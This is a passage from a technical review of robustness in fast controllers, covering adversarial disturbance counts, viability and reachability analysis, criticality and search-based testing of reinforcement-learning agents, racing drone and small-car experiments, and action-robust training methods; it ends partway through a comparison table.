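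Computing either version for a given policy starts by fixing the policy's action in each state, so that only the adversary has choices to make. The expected version is then a stochastic shortest path problem. A linear program finds the smallest expected number of disturbances that makes the failure probability high enough, in time polynomial in the size of the model. The worst case takes a series of linear programs. The first finds the highest failure probability that one disturbance can cause, the second uses that result to find the highest for two, and so on until the probability violates the requirement.

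Finding the policy with the highest breaking point is harder, because it requires solving a game between the planner and the adversary. In the worst-case version, the best policy's actions may have to depend on how many disturbances have already happened, since how much risk is acceptable depends on how many the adversary has left.

Sometimes no finite number of disturbances is enough to make a policy fail. For example, the adversary can stop a parked car from crossing an open field only by blocking every attempt to accelerate, forever. In such cases, Grover and colleagues measure how often the adversary has to act, which for the parked car is at every step.

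A breaking point also depends on what counts as a disturbance. If an error can turn braking into acceleration, the car at speed 5 moves six cells instead of four and then needs another 15 to stop. That error uses up 11 spare cells, so even the driver with ten has a breaking point of 1. Grover and colleagues count all disturbances equally, partly because realistic weights are hard to assign, and suggest weighting them as future work. Their paper presents definitions, algorithms and proofs but no experiments.

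### Errors of limited size

If every steering command is off by a degree or two, the useful measure is how large the errors can be before they cause a failure. Counting them doesn't help, because there is one at every step.

Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, answer it for running machines. They list all pairs of a state and an action, then delete the ones that a controller cannot afford to use. Without errors, the procedure is:

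1. Delete every pair that leads directly to failure.
2. Delete every pair that leads to a state with no pairs left.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

In Racetrack, a car at speed 3 with two free cells before a wall can brake to speed 2, which moves it two cells and leaves it right in front of the wall. The first step does not delete this state-action pair because the car has not crashed. From the new state, even braking moves the car one cell, into the wall, so the first step deletes all of that state's pairs. The second step then deletes the pair that led to it. The states that still have a pair at the end form the viability kernel. The controller can avoid failure forever from these states, and all others are either failures or unrecoverable.

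To allow for errors, Heim and Spröwitz delete more pairs. If the action can be off by up to η in either direction, they delete a pair whenever some error within that range would cause a failure or lead to a state with no pairs left. They repeat this until nothing changes, and call the remaining pairs the robust set. A controller that starts in a state from this set and only uses pairs in the set never fails as long as errors stay within η. Gaussian noise has no limit, so with it one can only give the probability that the controller lasts a certain time.

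They applied this to two simple models of a runner, each a body on a springy leg. One leg is a straight spring, and the other has two segments with a spring at the knee. The state is the height of the body at the top of each bounce, measured as a share of its total energy, and the action is the angle at which the leg lands. On a grid of 800 by 800 state-action pairs, the robust set of the straight leg was empty once the angle could be off by more than 10.75 degrees, while the jointed leg tolerated an error of 20 degrees.

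Without errors, the two legs had the same viability kernel, but the jointed leg had 36% more state-action pairs. A map of the unrecoverable states would therefore look the same for both legs, even though one tolerates nearly twice as much error as the other. The limits of 10.75 and 20 degrees are for the best possible controller. A fast controller may use pairs outside the robust set and fail with much smaller errors.

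Suppose the earlier car, which can brake at 1 metre per second squared, has brakes that may deliver up to 10% less force than commanded. At speed v, it is guaranteed to stop in time only if it is at least v²/1.8 metres from the wall, compared with v²/2 for perfect brakes. At 10 m/s that is 55.6 m instead of 50 m. On the fastest 100 m trip, the car gets closer to the wall than this limit about 0.3 seconds before it starts to brake, and remains too close until it stops.

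Robust sets do not distinguish between the Racetrack drivers. If a brake may fail completely at every step, no moving car that has to brake for a wall is in the robust set, whether it has five spare cells or fifty. A breaking point is the better measure here because the number of failures matters.

### Reachability and its cost

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the same kind of boundary for systems that move continuously. It works backwards from the unsafe states to find the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure. For each state s, it computes a value V(s), the minimum distance from danger that the controller can guarantee from then on, whatever the disturbance does. Where V is negative, the disturbance can force a failure. V is the solution to a partial differential equation, which engineers usually solve numerically on a grid.

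For the car at distance x from the wall and speed v, V = x − v²/2 with perfect brakes. This is the function F from the switching curve with its sign reversed. With brakes that may be 10% weak, V = x − v²/1.8. At 10 m/s and 52 m from the wall, V is 2 m with perfect brakes but −3.6 m with weak ones, so the state is no longer safe.

The main obstacle is the number of grid points. With 100 values per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Heim and Spröwitz call the general problem intractable for this reason. They note that faster algorithms can approximate the sets in 6 to 10 dimensions for particular classes of systems.

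Their own solution was to simplify the model of the robot. The simulated one-legged robot had eight state variables and two motor torques, so a grid with 20 values per dimension would have about ten trillion points. They instead described each bounce by four numbers (the height and speed at the top, the landing angle and the thrust), which reduced the grid to 160,000 points. An optimiser then adjusted the springiness of the leg to enlarge the set of viable pairs. The viable pairs' share of the grid rose from 0.08 to 0.23 after about three and a half hours on a 28-core computer. The method relies on a lower-level controller to make the real leg behave as the four-number model predicts.

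### Replacing actions at random

Many learned policies control systems that have a simulator but no explicit model. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measure how much reward a policy would lose by taking a few bad actions at a given moment. They replace the policy's next n actions with random ones, let the policy take over again, and compare the total reward with what it would have received without the random actions. The average loss is the criticality of that moment.

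Suppose a safe stop is worth 1 and a crash 0, and a random action is equally likely to brake, coast or accelerate. For the car at speed 5 on a dry road with no spare cells, one random action causes a crash two times out of three, so the criticality is 0.67. With five spare cells, only accelerating causes a crash, so the criticality is 0.33.

In an unrecoverable state, the criticality is zero because random actions cannot make the result worse. A low value can therefore mean either that the policy is safe or that failure is already unavoidable. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that criticality is low when the agent's own actions are about to destroy it.

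The estimate requires many simulated runs from the same moment, which take too long while the agent is acting. As a faster substitute, Grushin and colleagues use the gap between the highest and lowest scores the network gives to the agent's possible actions. If the scores are all similar, the choice of action probably matters little. The researchers collected 1,000 samples for each agent and used them to set, for each gap size, a limit that 95% of losses should not exceed. In tests on separate samples, 93% to 100% of losses stayed within the limit.

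From this they derive what they call a safety margin, the number of consecutive random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance. They computed it for agents trained by two methods, A3C and APE-X, on the Atari games Pong and Beamrider. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the A3C agent's margin at a tolerance of 1 unit of reward averaged 9.2 actions over the game and 2.5 just before the agent was destroyed. The APE-X agent's averages were 4.7 and 2.0.

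The gap just before the agent's destruction was among the largest 5% of all gaps in 47% of the A3C agent's games, but in only 22% of the APE-X agent's. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised the most critical 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. They did not test this with people, and intervening one step before destruction may be too late to help.

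Criticality is an average over random actions, so it can understate the danger of a particular mistake. If one of Racetrack's nine actions is fatal and the other eight are harmless, a random action causes a crash only 11% of the time, but a learned policy that consistently picks the fatal action crashes every time.

### Searching near the boundary

Testers can also look for states in which one wrong action is fatal and put the policy there. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) call these boundary states in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Failure is still avoidable in a boundary state, but at least one action can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. Gros and colleagues called such an action fatal in Racetrack.

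Tappler and colleagues find boundary states with a search program that tries to solve the task itself. It tries one action after another, and when it runs into a failure, it goes back to the last state with an untried action. The boundary states are the states on its successful route where it had to turn back. If actions have random outcomes, the program repeats each action. It needs 22 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten.

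The simplest test replays the successful route up to a boundary state and then lets the learned policy take over. The policy fails if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps (40 in the experiments). A second test hands over control a little before or after the boundary state. A third goes back k steps from the boundary state and tries every possible sequence of k actions before handing over, which amounts to making k deliberate errors in a row. Some of these sequences may leave the policy in an unrecoverable state, where failure does not measure its ability to recover.

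Tappler and colleagues tested Super Mario Bros. agents that had different sets of moves. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the simplest tests. The agent with the most moves failed about 38%, although both had trained for 80,000 games. Giving the agents control slightly away from the boundary states exposed failures that the simplest tests had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a computer cluster.

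The search program chose the starting states, so these rates are not crash probabilities. An agent can fail every test that starts in a boundary state even if it would never enter one by itself. The Q-learning driver in the Racetrack study may have been an example, since it made more fatal choices than the passive network but crashed far less. These tests measure how well a policy recovers from dangerous states, so they need to be combined with ordinary runs that show how often it enters them.

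*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that the method can also miss hazards, because one successful route may not pass them all. It adds that trying every action takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. Mazouni and colleagues add that testers must solve the task before they can test anything, and that the method is hard to apply when outcomes are random.

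### Are worst cases too unlikely to matter?

A policy can have a low crash probability and still have a breaking point of 1. If each braking action fails 0.1% of the time, the driver with no spare cells crashes in 0.5% of stops, even though a single failure is enough to cause a crash. A higher breaking point does not guarantee fewer crashes either. At a failure rate of 10%, a route with one stop and no spare cells ends in a crash 41% of the time. A route with ten stops and five spare cells at each has a breaking point of 2, but it ends in a crash 55% of the time because it has more chances for errors.

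When errors are rare and independent, a policy's crash probability is closely related to its breaking point, the smallest number of failures that can cause a crash. Suppose a run has n steps, each action fails with probability p, and the breaking point is k. The crash probability is then at most the number of ways to choose k steps out of n, multiplied by pᵏ. For 20 steps and a failure rate of 0.1%, this upper limit is 2% with a breaking point of 1, about 0.02% with a breaking point of 2, and about one in a million with a breaking point of 3. At a failure rate of 10%, the limit exceeds 100% for all three breaking points, so it is useless.

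One objection to worst-case measures is that real disturbances aren't timed to do the most damage. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, an action error is fatal at only one of them, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The breaking point is 1, but the policy crashes in about one run in a million, and slowing it down to remove that risk may not be worthwhile. Grover and colleagues accept part of this objection. They consider an adversary with unlimited disturbances too pessimistic, because planning against one can rule out efficient routes unnecessarily, so they limit the number of disturbances.

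One argument for considering the worst case is that the figure of one in a million comes from a model of the errors, which may be wrong. Grover and colleagues argue that an accurate model can be hard to define, and counting errors doesn't require one. Learned policies make this problem worse, because a deterministic network that errs at the one fatal step crashes every time it gets there. However, a high breaking point is also much less useful when errors occur together, as on the patch of ice described earlier.

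If the breaking point is 1, an engineer can list the steps at which a single error makes the policy fail. A run of 20 steps has at most 20 such steps, so it is practical to check what the policy does at each one and how often its actions go wrong there. If the breaking point is 2, there are up to 190 pairs of steps to check, and the engineer also has to know whether the first error makes the second more likely.

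## Do real race cars and drones show the same fragility?

Planned trajectories that use a vehicle's full force fail easily in experiments with racing drones and small race cars, but some learned controllers are both faster and more reliable on the real machines than controllers that follow planned trajectories. These experiments test a mixture of errors, whereas the only error on Racetrack's wet road is that an acceleration sometimes fails to take effect. On a physical vehicle, motors deliver less force than commanded, commands take effect late, grip changes and position estimates are slightly off, often all at once.

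### Drones on unfamiliar tracks

In *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to race a simulated four-rotor drone through a series of gates. Each network received the drone's motion and the positions of the next two gates, and set the thrust of each rotor. Training rewarded progress along the straight lines between gate centres and penalised hitting a gate. On three fixed tracks, the drone's laps took at most 5.2% longer than time-optimal trajectories computed with full knowledge of the track.

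The researchers then added an optional safety reward, which subtracts points when the drone is near a gate but away from the line through the gate's centre. They trained the networks on one track with randomly moved and turned gates, then tested each network on 1,000 new layouts of that track.

| Safety reward | Lap on the original track | Crashes in 1,000 layouts | Average margin at a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
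| None | 8.32 s | 25 | 0.67 m |
| Short range | 8.42 s | 8 | 0.95 m |
| Long range | 8.48 s | 6 | 0.94 m |

Laps that took about 1% longer had two thirds fewer crashes. Extending the range of the safety reward added another 0.06 seconds, and there were two fewer crashes, which could be chance. As with the spare cells in the braking example, the first bit of extra room helped the most.

A harder test used 1,000 new tracks. A network trained on random tracks from the start crashed on 71 of them. When training began with nearly straight tracks and moved to harder ones as the network improved, crashes fell to 47, and adding the safety reward cut them to 26. These figures come from one selected network per method. Song and colleagues give no lap times for this test, so it is unknown how much time the safety reward adds on unfamiliar tracks.

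These crashes are evidence of policy errors, because the tests changed the gates without disturbing the commands. The network's observations mattered more than the safety reward. On the track with movable gates, a network that observed only the next gate crashed in 23% of layouts, compared with 2.5% for one that observed two. The first network presumably entered many gates at a speed or angle that left it badly placed for the next one.

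In a flight with a physical drone, a separate controller followed a trajectory recorded from the network's flight in simulation. The drone reached 60 km/h but strayed far from the trajectory.

### Planned trajectories and learned control

A later experiment examined why following a fast trajectory is so hard. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers on the same seven-gate track:

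- Trajectory tracking computes a time-optimal trajectory in advance, which takes hours, and then follows it with model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model of the drone to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first command and plans again.
- Contouring control also uses MPC, but its reference is a path without a timetable. It maximises progress along the path and penalises distance from it.
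- The learned controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It earns reward for getting closer to the centre of the next gate and loses 10 points for a collision. It has no reference path.

All three used the same simple model of the drone for planning or training. The first tests ran in simulation from 50 random starting positions, initially with that model and then with a more realistic one that includes detailed aerodynamics. Commands in both simulations took effect 40 milliseconds late. The tests with the simple model also varied the air resistance and the thrust that each command produced. The last tests used a physical drone.

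| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | no lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The percentages are success rates. With the simple model, faster controllers failed more often, as the Racetrack results would suggest. With the realistic model and the physical drone, the learned controller was both the fastest and the most reliable. Contouring control's times may make it look faster than it was, because only completed laps have a time.

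The physical drone crashed immediately after launch when it tracked the time-optimal trajectory, which, like other bang-bang plans, left no thrust in reserve for corrections. An earlier team had made trajectory tracking work by planning with less thrust than their drone could deliver. Their drone completed every run, but a lap took 6.12 seconds, 24% longer than the ideal 4.92. The learned controller was 13% faster than this reduced-thrust method but less reliable, failing in 15% of its runs on the physical drone.

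### Why did the learned controller win?

Song and colleagues considered two explanations. Reinforcement learning might find better solutions to the same problem, or it might solve a better problem. To test the first, they trained a network to follow the time-optimal trajectory, using the same measure of tracking error as MPC. The network followed it less accurately than MPC did, and both failed with the realistic drone, so the learning method alone did not make the controller robust.

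The researchers then trained a network to make progress towards the gates, without varying the drone's properties. It passed every gate with both the simple and the realistic model. They concluded that the network succeeded because of its objective. A network rewarded for progress can change its route after a disturbance, but a tracking controller has to return to the reference even when another route through the gate would be just as good.

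Following a fixed timetable makes this worse. Suppose a plan has the drone accelerate from rest at 20 metres per second squared, and a weak battery reduces the acceleration by 5%. The drone is half a metre behind the plan after one second and two metres behind after two. It has no spare thrust to catch up along the planned route, so a controller that tries to rejoin the plan may cut a corner and hit a gate. *Efficient and Robust Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning and Control for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2023) describes a controller that relaxes the timetable by adjusting the time allowed for each part of the trajectory during the flight.

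Some of the learned controller's robustness may also come from giving up a little speed for more room. The controller was 0.22 seconds slower than trajectory tracking with the simple model, and the network trained for progress kept further from the edges of the gates. But that slowdown was about 4% in the simple model, while the earlier team's thrust limit slowed a real drone by 24%. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a uniform reduction in thrust looks like an inefficient way to gain reliability, because it slows the drone even on stretches where an error would do no harm.

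A learned controller also flew a more powerful drone that could produce thrust up to 12 times its weight. The drone reached 108 km/h and used full throttle. In one flight, an old battery lost so much voltage that the laps took longer, but the drone completed all 15 laps of the test. If each lap had the same independent chance of failure, 15 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% per lap at 95% confidence.

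In June 2022, this kind of controller raced in Zurich against three professional pilots, two of whom had won international championships. It set the fastest laps, varied less from lap to lap, and flew closer to the edges of the gates than the pilots did. Cameras around the arena measured its position almost exactly, and Song and colleagues give this as part of the reason it could fly with smaller margins. The danger of flying close to a gate depends on how large the drone's errors are likely to be.

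### Copying a time-optimal planner

On Racetrack, networks that copied a time-optimal planner were the most fragile policies. The closest equivalent with drones is *Sequence Modeling for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Trajectory Optimization with Sampling-based Robustness Analysis* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Their planner calculates how fast the drone can fly each part of a fixed path without exceeding the limits of its motors. This takes about 10 seconds per path, so they trained neural networks on 10,000 planned flights to produce a similar result in a fraction of the time. A conventional controller then flies the predicted trajectory.

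Small errors in the copied plan can require more thrust than the motors can produce. One of the networks, a transformer, planned flights that were on average 2.35% shorter than the planner's, but the simulated drone crashed or deviated by more than a metre on 72% of the test paths. With the best network, a recurrent type called an LSTM, the drone did so on 4% of the paths, and with the planner it never did.

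Mao and colleagues then tested how small changes to the path affect the LSTM's predictions. For each point on a predicted trajectory, they simulated whether the tracking controller could bring the drone from its actual state to the next planned state in the time available. The states from which this is possible form a backward reachable tube. Computing this tube resembles the reachability calculation described earlier, but works backwards from a target instead of from danger. They estimated the tube by sampling and repeated the test with LSTMs also trained on randomly shifted paths.

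| Shift of the test path | Trained on exact paths | Trained with shifts of 0.01 | Trained with shifts of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.234 m, 90.0% | 0.094 m, 94.3% | 0.127 m, 92.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.790 m, 78.8% | 0.093 m, 94.5% | 0.126 m, 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.739 m, 70.0% | 0.448 m, 91.4% | 0.127 m, 92.9% |

The first figure is the drone's largest deviation from the path, averaged over the test flights, and the second is the share of points from which the controller could reach the next planned state. The training data gave each shifted path the speeds of the original path, which taught the network not to overreact to small changes. On the most heavily shifted paths, the network trained with shifts of 0.1 took 0.3% longer than the optimum, compared with 3.2% for the one trained on exact paths. But when the test path hardly changed, the network trained with shifts of 0.1 was less accurate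 than the one trained with shifts of 0.01.

These shifts disturb the network's input and lead to errors in its plan. They do not test what happens when a rotor fails to carry out a command during flight.

Mao and colleagues tested a small physical drone on eight paths, with its speed limited to 2 m/s. The planner's flights averaged 7.98 seconds, and those of a network trained with shifts of 0.001 averaged 8.36 seconds. A workshop version of the paper reports 8.11 seconds for a network trained with shifts of 0.01. The average largest deviations were similar, between 35 and 37 cm. But the network trained with shifts of 0.01 crashed in all five trials of one path, even though the path looked simple. A deterministic network produces the same plan from the same input, so one bad plan could have caused all five crashes.

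### Small race cars

Cars also depend on tyre grip, which is hard to predict when a car is close to sliding. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, tested racing policies on F1TENTH, a platform for small self-driving race cars. They trained networks in simulation and ran them on the car without further training, on a track 17 metres long and 1 metre wide.

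To prepare the networks for errors in the simulator, they used domain randomisation, changing the model's properties at random between training runs. When they varied only the tyres' grip, more variation made laps slower but kept the car closer to the track. Varying everything, including the car's mass and weight distribution, made laps slower and sent the car further off the track than varying grip alone. The network had no memory from which to work out how the current car behaved, so it had to use one policy for every car, which fitted no particular car well.

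The form of the commands affected how well a network drove the real car, even though it made little difference in simulation. One network set the wheel speed directly, and another set how quickly the wheel speed changed, which prevents sudden jumps. On the real car, the network with direct control often left the track by more than 20 cm and could not complete 10 laps without crashing. This is one of the clearer examples of fragility to how a vehicle carries out its actions, because the researchers kept the rest of the training the same.

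Ignoring delay in training had a different effect, making the real car slower but no less safe. The steering and motor take time to respond, and a network trained without this lag turned too late. Its average lap took 6.79 seconds, compared with 5.77 for the standard network, but it spent less time outside the track.

Czechmanowski and colleagues also compared the standard network with MPC and with a human who had placed fifth in a Polish championship for radio-controlled cars. Each drove 20 laps.

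| Driver | Fastest clean lap | Average lap | Off-track score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network | 5.561 s | 5.768 s | 0.0022 |
| MPC | 5.639 s | 5.804 s | 0.0008 |
| Human | 5.847 s | 5.939 s | 0.0197 |

The score multiplies the distance outside the track by the time spent there, averaged per lap. A score of 0.002 means being 2 cm outside for a tenth of a second. The network set the fastest lap, but its average lead over MPC was 0.036 seconds, well within the normal variation between laps, and it left the track more. The human was slower and less precise, though the surface was more slippery than on the tracks he was used to.

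### Learning on the car itself

A car can learn on the real track without a simulator, so simulator errors don't affect its training. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) trained F1TENTH cars this way for 20 to 33 minutes, the life of one battery. In the fastest version, a conventional controller called MAP follows a racing line while accounting for tyre grip, and a neural network adds corrections to its steering and speed. If the car leaves the track or points too far from the direction of the racing line, MAP takes over until the car is back on course. The permitted angle widens after each successful lap and narrows after the car leaves the track.

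After training, the car drove until it had completed 20 laps without leaving the track. The table gives average lap times and how many times the car left the track along the way. The researchers trained the learned version three times in each setting, and the table gives the highest count from any one of those training runs.

| Track and tyres | MPC | MAP alone | MAP with learned corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
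| C-track, high grip | 11.95 s, 0 | 10.50 s, 0 | 9.56 s, 2 |
| C-track, low grip | 13.25 s, 0 | 13.45 s, 0 | 12.50 s, 1 |
| Y-track, high grip | 10.04 s, 1 | 8.62 s, 0 | 7.97 s, 5 |

The learned corrections cut lap times by 7% to 9% but made the car leave the track more often. Most of these violations were slight cuts at corners, not necessarily crashes. With low-grip tyres, however, the learned version's lap times varied only half as much as MAP's. MPC was much slower than MAP on the Y-track and still left the track once.

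Hildisch and colleagues tested the three networks trained on the C-track on the Y-track, which was new to them. One beat MAP's lap times after a single collision, but the other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the runs. After training for another battery charge, all three drove reliably, with at most two violations each. The car and tyres were the same throughout, so the failures came from unfamiliar corners and not from weaker motors or lower grip.

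### Taking more risk only when the outcome is clearer

A policy that learns on a real car has to crash it at least occasionally to find where the limits are. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) tried to reduce these crashes for a small rally car on rough ground, where it can also roll over. They describe the same conflict between speed and safety as the Racetrack study does.

One method judges an action by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst few per cent of outcomes. Suppose a fast action earns 100 points 95% of the time and loses 100 points 5% of the time, while a slow action always earns 80. The fast action has the higher average, 90 points. But half of its worst 10% of outcomes are gains of 100 and half are losses of 100, so its CVaR is zero and the method chooses the slow action.

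The car estimates these outcomes from its own experience, so early on its estimates can be badly wrong for actions it has hardly tried. RACER therefore trains several networks to predict the outcomes and combines their predictions. Where the predictions differ, the most pessimistic ones dominate the worst few per cent, so the car tends to avoid unfamiliar actions. The car also starts with a narrow range of cautious commands, and RACER raises the limits only when the networks predict that actions near the current limit are safe.

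Stachowicz and Levine report that this increased the car's final speed by more than 10% and cut failures during training by more than half, with almost no failures at high speed. The failure count includes failures caused by exploration, so it doesn't measure the finished policy's crash rate. The result does show that a car can learn cautiously and still become fast, because a car that crashes less gets more useful practice at speed.

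### Which errors were at work?

None of these experiments repeats Racetrack's wet-road test on a real vehicle, but some of the errors act much like action perturbations. A drone produces less thrust than commanded when its battery loses voltage, and a slippery surface reduces the effect of braking or steering. Both errors can persist for many steps, so they resemble a constantly weak brake more than Racetrack's independent failures.

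A delay makes every action late. At 108 km/h, a drone that starts a turn 40 milliseconds late starts it 1.2 metres too far along the track. A controller can compensate if it knows the delay, as the networks trained with steering lag did, but if the delay changes unexpectedly, the controller will mistime its actions.

Sensing errors mattered less in these experiments than they would outdoors. Cameras around the test area measured the positions of Song's and Mao's physical drones and Czechmanowski's car. Hildisch's cars used onboard laser scanners and motion sensors on a track they had already mapped. A controller that succeeds with precise position measurements may need wider margins if it must estimate its position from a shaky onboard camera, even if the motors work perfectly.

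### Does speed itself cause fragility?

High speed in competition suggests that a controller can handle real disturbances. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to control at a vehicle's limits, ahead of expert humans and the best MPC. Its examples include Swift, a drone system that used only onboard sensors to beat champion pilots, and a policy with superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. However, Hildisch and colleagues note that earlier learned controllers had consistently been slower than conventional ones on real cars.

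Such results show that the faster of two controllers is not always the more fragile. On a physical drone, a policy trained for gate progress flew faster and succeeded more often than a planned trajectory. The planned trajectory was fastest only under its own model, much as the routes that the Racetrack imitators copied were fastest only on a dry road.

The evidence does support a weaker claim, that for a given controller and level of error, going faster usually leaves less room for correction. The same drone network crashed less when a safety reward made it slightly slower, and cars trained with more variation in grip drove slower but stayed closer to the track. Hildisch's learned corrections made a reliable car faster but less precise. A better controller can improve both speed and reliability, but its designer still has to choose how much of that improvement to use for speed.

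To measure this trade-off directly, researchers would need to train the same controller for several target lap times and count its crashes under the same action errors. The 2021 drone experiment comes closest, but it has only three settings and tested moved gates instead of failed commands.

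## How is robustness gained, and what does it cost in time?

Engineers can make a fast policy more robust by training it with action errors, or by keeping some force or distance in reserve when they plan its course. Either way, the policy is usually slower when no errors occur. The extra time is easy to calculate for a planned reserve but harder to determine for trained policies, because most experiments report total reward instead of time.

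### Planning for the worst error

On the cliff grid, SARSA found a safer route because its estimates included its own random moves. Tessler and colleagues replace the random moves with an adversary that picks the most harmful error. In their replacement problem, the adversary chooses the action with probability α at each step. In their mixture problem, the policy's action a and the adversary's action b are combined at every step into (1 − α)a + αb. The aim in both is to find the policy with the highest expected reward against the adversary that harms it most.

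The replacement problem has a simple Bellman equation, which *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* gives for tasks with a fixed number of steps:

V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · min over b of Q(s, b).

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if action a takes effect in s and the adversary stays active afterwards. The policy's choice and the adversary's choice appear in separate terms, so the policy still takes the action with the highest Q, as it would without an adversary. The policy is cautious because a state from which one bad action is fatal has a low value, which lowers the Q values of actions that lead there.

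How cautious this makes a policy depends on what the adversary can do. For the Racetrack car that brakes for a wall from speed 5, a failed brake at speed v uses up v spare cells, but an adversary that turns braking into acceleration uses up 2v + 1. These are the crash probabilities if either error happens with probability 10% at each step:

| Spare cells | Brake fails | Adversary accelerates |
|---|---|---|
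| 0 | 41% | 41% |
| 5 | 8% | 30% |
| 10 | 1% | 17% |

If the only error is that the brakes sometimes fail, ten spare cells are nearly enough. Against the adversary, the car still crashes in one stop out of six with the same ten cells, so a planner that prepares for the adversary will brake even earlier. On a real wet road, most of that extra room would waste time. This is the main objection to worst-case planning, and it applies even when the planner's error rate is exactly right.

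### When the best policy is random

The replacement problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in the mixture problem the best policy may have to choose at random. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-step example. The policy picks a number a between −1 and 1, the adversary picks b from the same range, and the reward is the square of the mixture (1 − α)a + αb. The policy is like a driver who must get as far as possible from a pillar straight ahead, on either side.

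If the policy always picks 1, the adversary picks −1 and the reward is (1 − 2α)². If the policy instead picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict which action to oppose, so its best choice is 0 and the reward is (1 − α)². For α = 0.1, randomizing raises the guaranteed reward from 0.64 to 0.81.

The random policy helps only if the adversary doesn't know the result of the coin flip. Tyres and motors don't react to a driver's plans, so the policy defends against a threat that ordinary execution errors don't pose. The example matters mainly because many algorithms, including the one Tessler and colleagues use, can only represent deterministic policies.

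### The training loop

For small problems with a table of states, Tessler and colleagues prove that alternating between the two players converges to the best robust value in the replacement problem. For simulated robots they use neural networks and have no such guarantee. Their method extends DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trains three networks: an actor that chooses the policy's actions, an adversary, and a critic that predicts total reward. The loop is:

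1. The actor and the adversary each propose an action, and the simulator executes the mixture or, in the replacement problem, one of the two at random.
2. The critic learns from the result how much reward to expect while both players are active.
3. The actor takes N small steps towards actions that the critic rates higher.
4. The adversary takes one small step towards actions that the critic rates lower.

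The researchers tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They tried five values of α between 0.01 and 0.2 and four values of N between 2 and 20, and trained each combination with five random seeds. For the replacement problem, an α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best, and they chose 0.1 with ten actor steps per adversary step. For the mixture problem, small changes to the settings could change the results radically. They again chose an α of 0.1, but with one actor step per adversary step.

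They then used these settings on other simulated robots and tested the finished policies with some chosen actions replaced by random ones and with altered body masses. In most tasks both versions earned more reward than ordinary DDPG, even when nothing disturbed the robot. One likely reason is that the adversary forces the actor to try things it would otherwise have missed. In the replacement problem, training with the adversary beat ordinary DDPG even without the random noise that usually drives exploration.

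The exception was a task in which a cart balances a pole, where training for the replacement problem produced a worse policy than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that either the settings were unsuitable because they came from a different robot, or the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task at all. If the second is right, α = 0.1 can be harmless in one task and prevent learning in another, and an engineer can't tell beforehand from the method which will happen.

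Giving the adversary more training steps than the actor also made the results worse. According to the theory, the order of the two players shouldn't matter in the replacement problem. The researchers suggest that the actor may have received too few updates, or that a stronger adversary drives training towards a poor solution more quickly.

### How much data does robust training need?

An adversary might be expected to make learning much slower, because the agent has to find out about harmful actions as well as good ones. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for tasks with a table of states, it need not. With S states, A actions and H steps per run, its algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best robust score after a number of runs that grows as

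S · A · H³ / ε²

for small ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot do better than this, and ordinary learning is the special case without an adversary, so the growth rate is the best possible. Earlier algorithms for general two-player games needed more runs by a factor of A or H².

The algorithm keeps a high and a low estimate of every Q value. The agent picks the action with the best high estimate, which makes it explore promising actions, and the simulated adversary picks the action with the worst low estimate. The two estimates converge as data accumulate. The gap between them bounds how far the current policy is from the best robust one, so it also certifies the policy's quality.

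The experiments used Cliff Walking and pole balancing, with an error rate of 0.2 in training. In the tests, some actions were random or came from a fixed adversary that stepped towards the cliff or pushed the cart left with a force of 0.5 newtons. The robust policies earned much more reward overall than those from a comparable method without an adversary. The result does not directly apply to a car driven by a large neural network, because the number of states would be enormous.

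### A less pessimistic adversary

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, report that policies trained alongside an adversary pay heavily for their robustness when disturbances are weak or absent. Their own method does without an adversary network. It limits each error δ to a maximum size ε and trains a second critic to predict the reward under the worst errors from the next step onwards:

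Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ min over δ of Q(s′, π(s′) + δ) ],

where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the policy's action there. A few steps of gradient descent find the worst δ approximately. An ordinary critic meanwhile predicts the reward without errors, and the policy learns from a weighted combination of both. Where the two critics push the policy's weights in opposing directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each push.

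This table compares average returns on four simulated robots. The first number in each cell is the return without disturbances, and the second is the return under the strongest attack the researchers tried. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 trained with random errors | Tessler's methods | Nie's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
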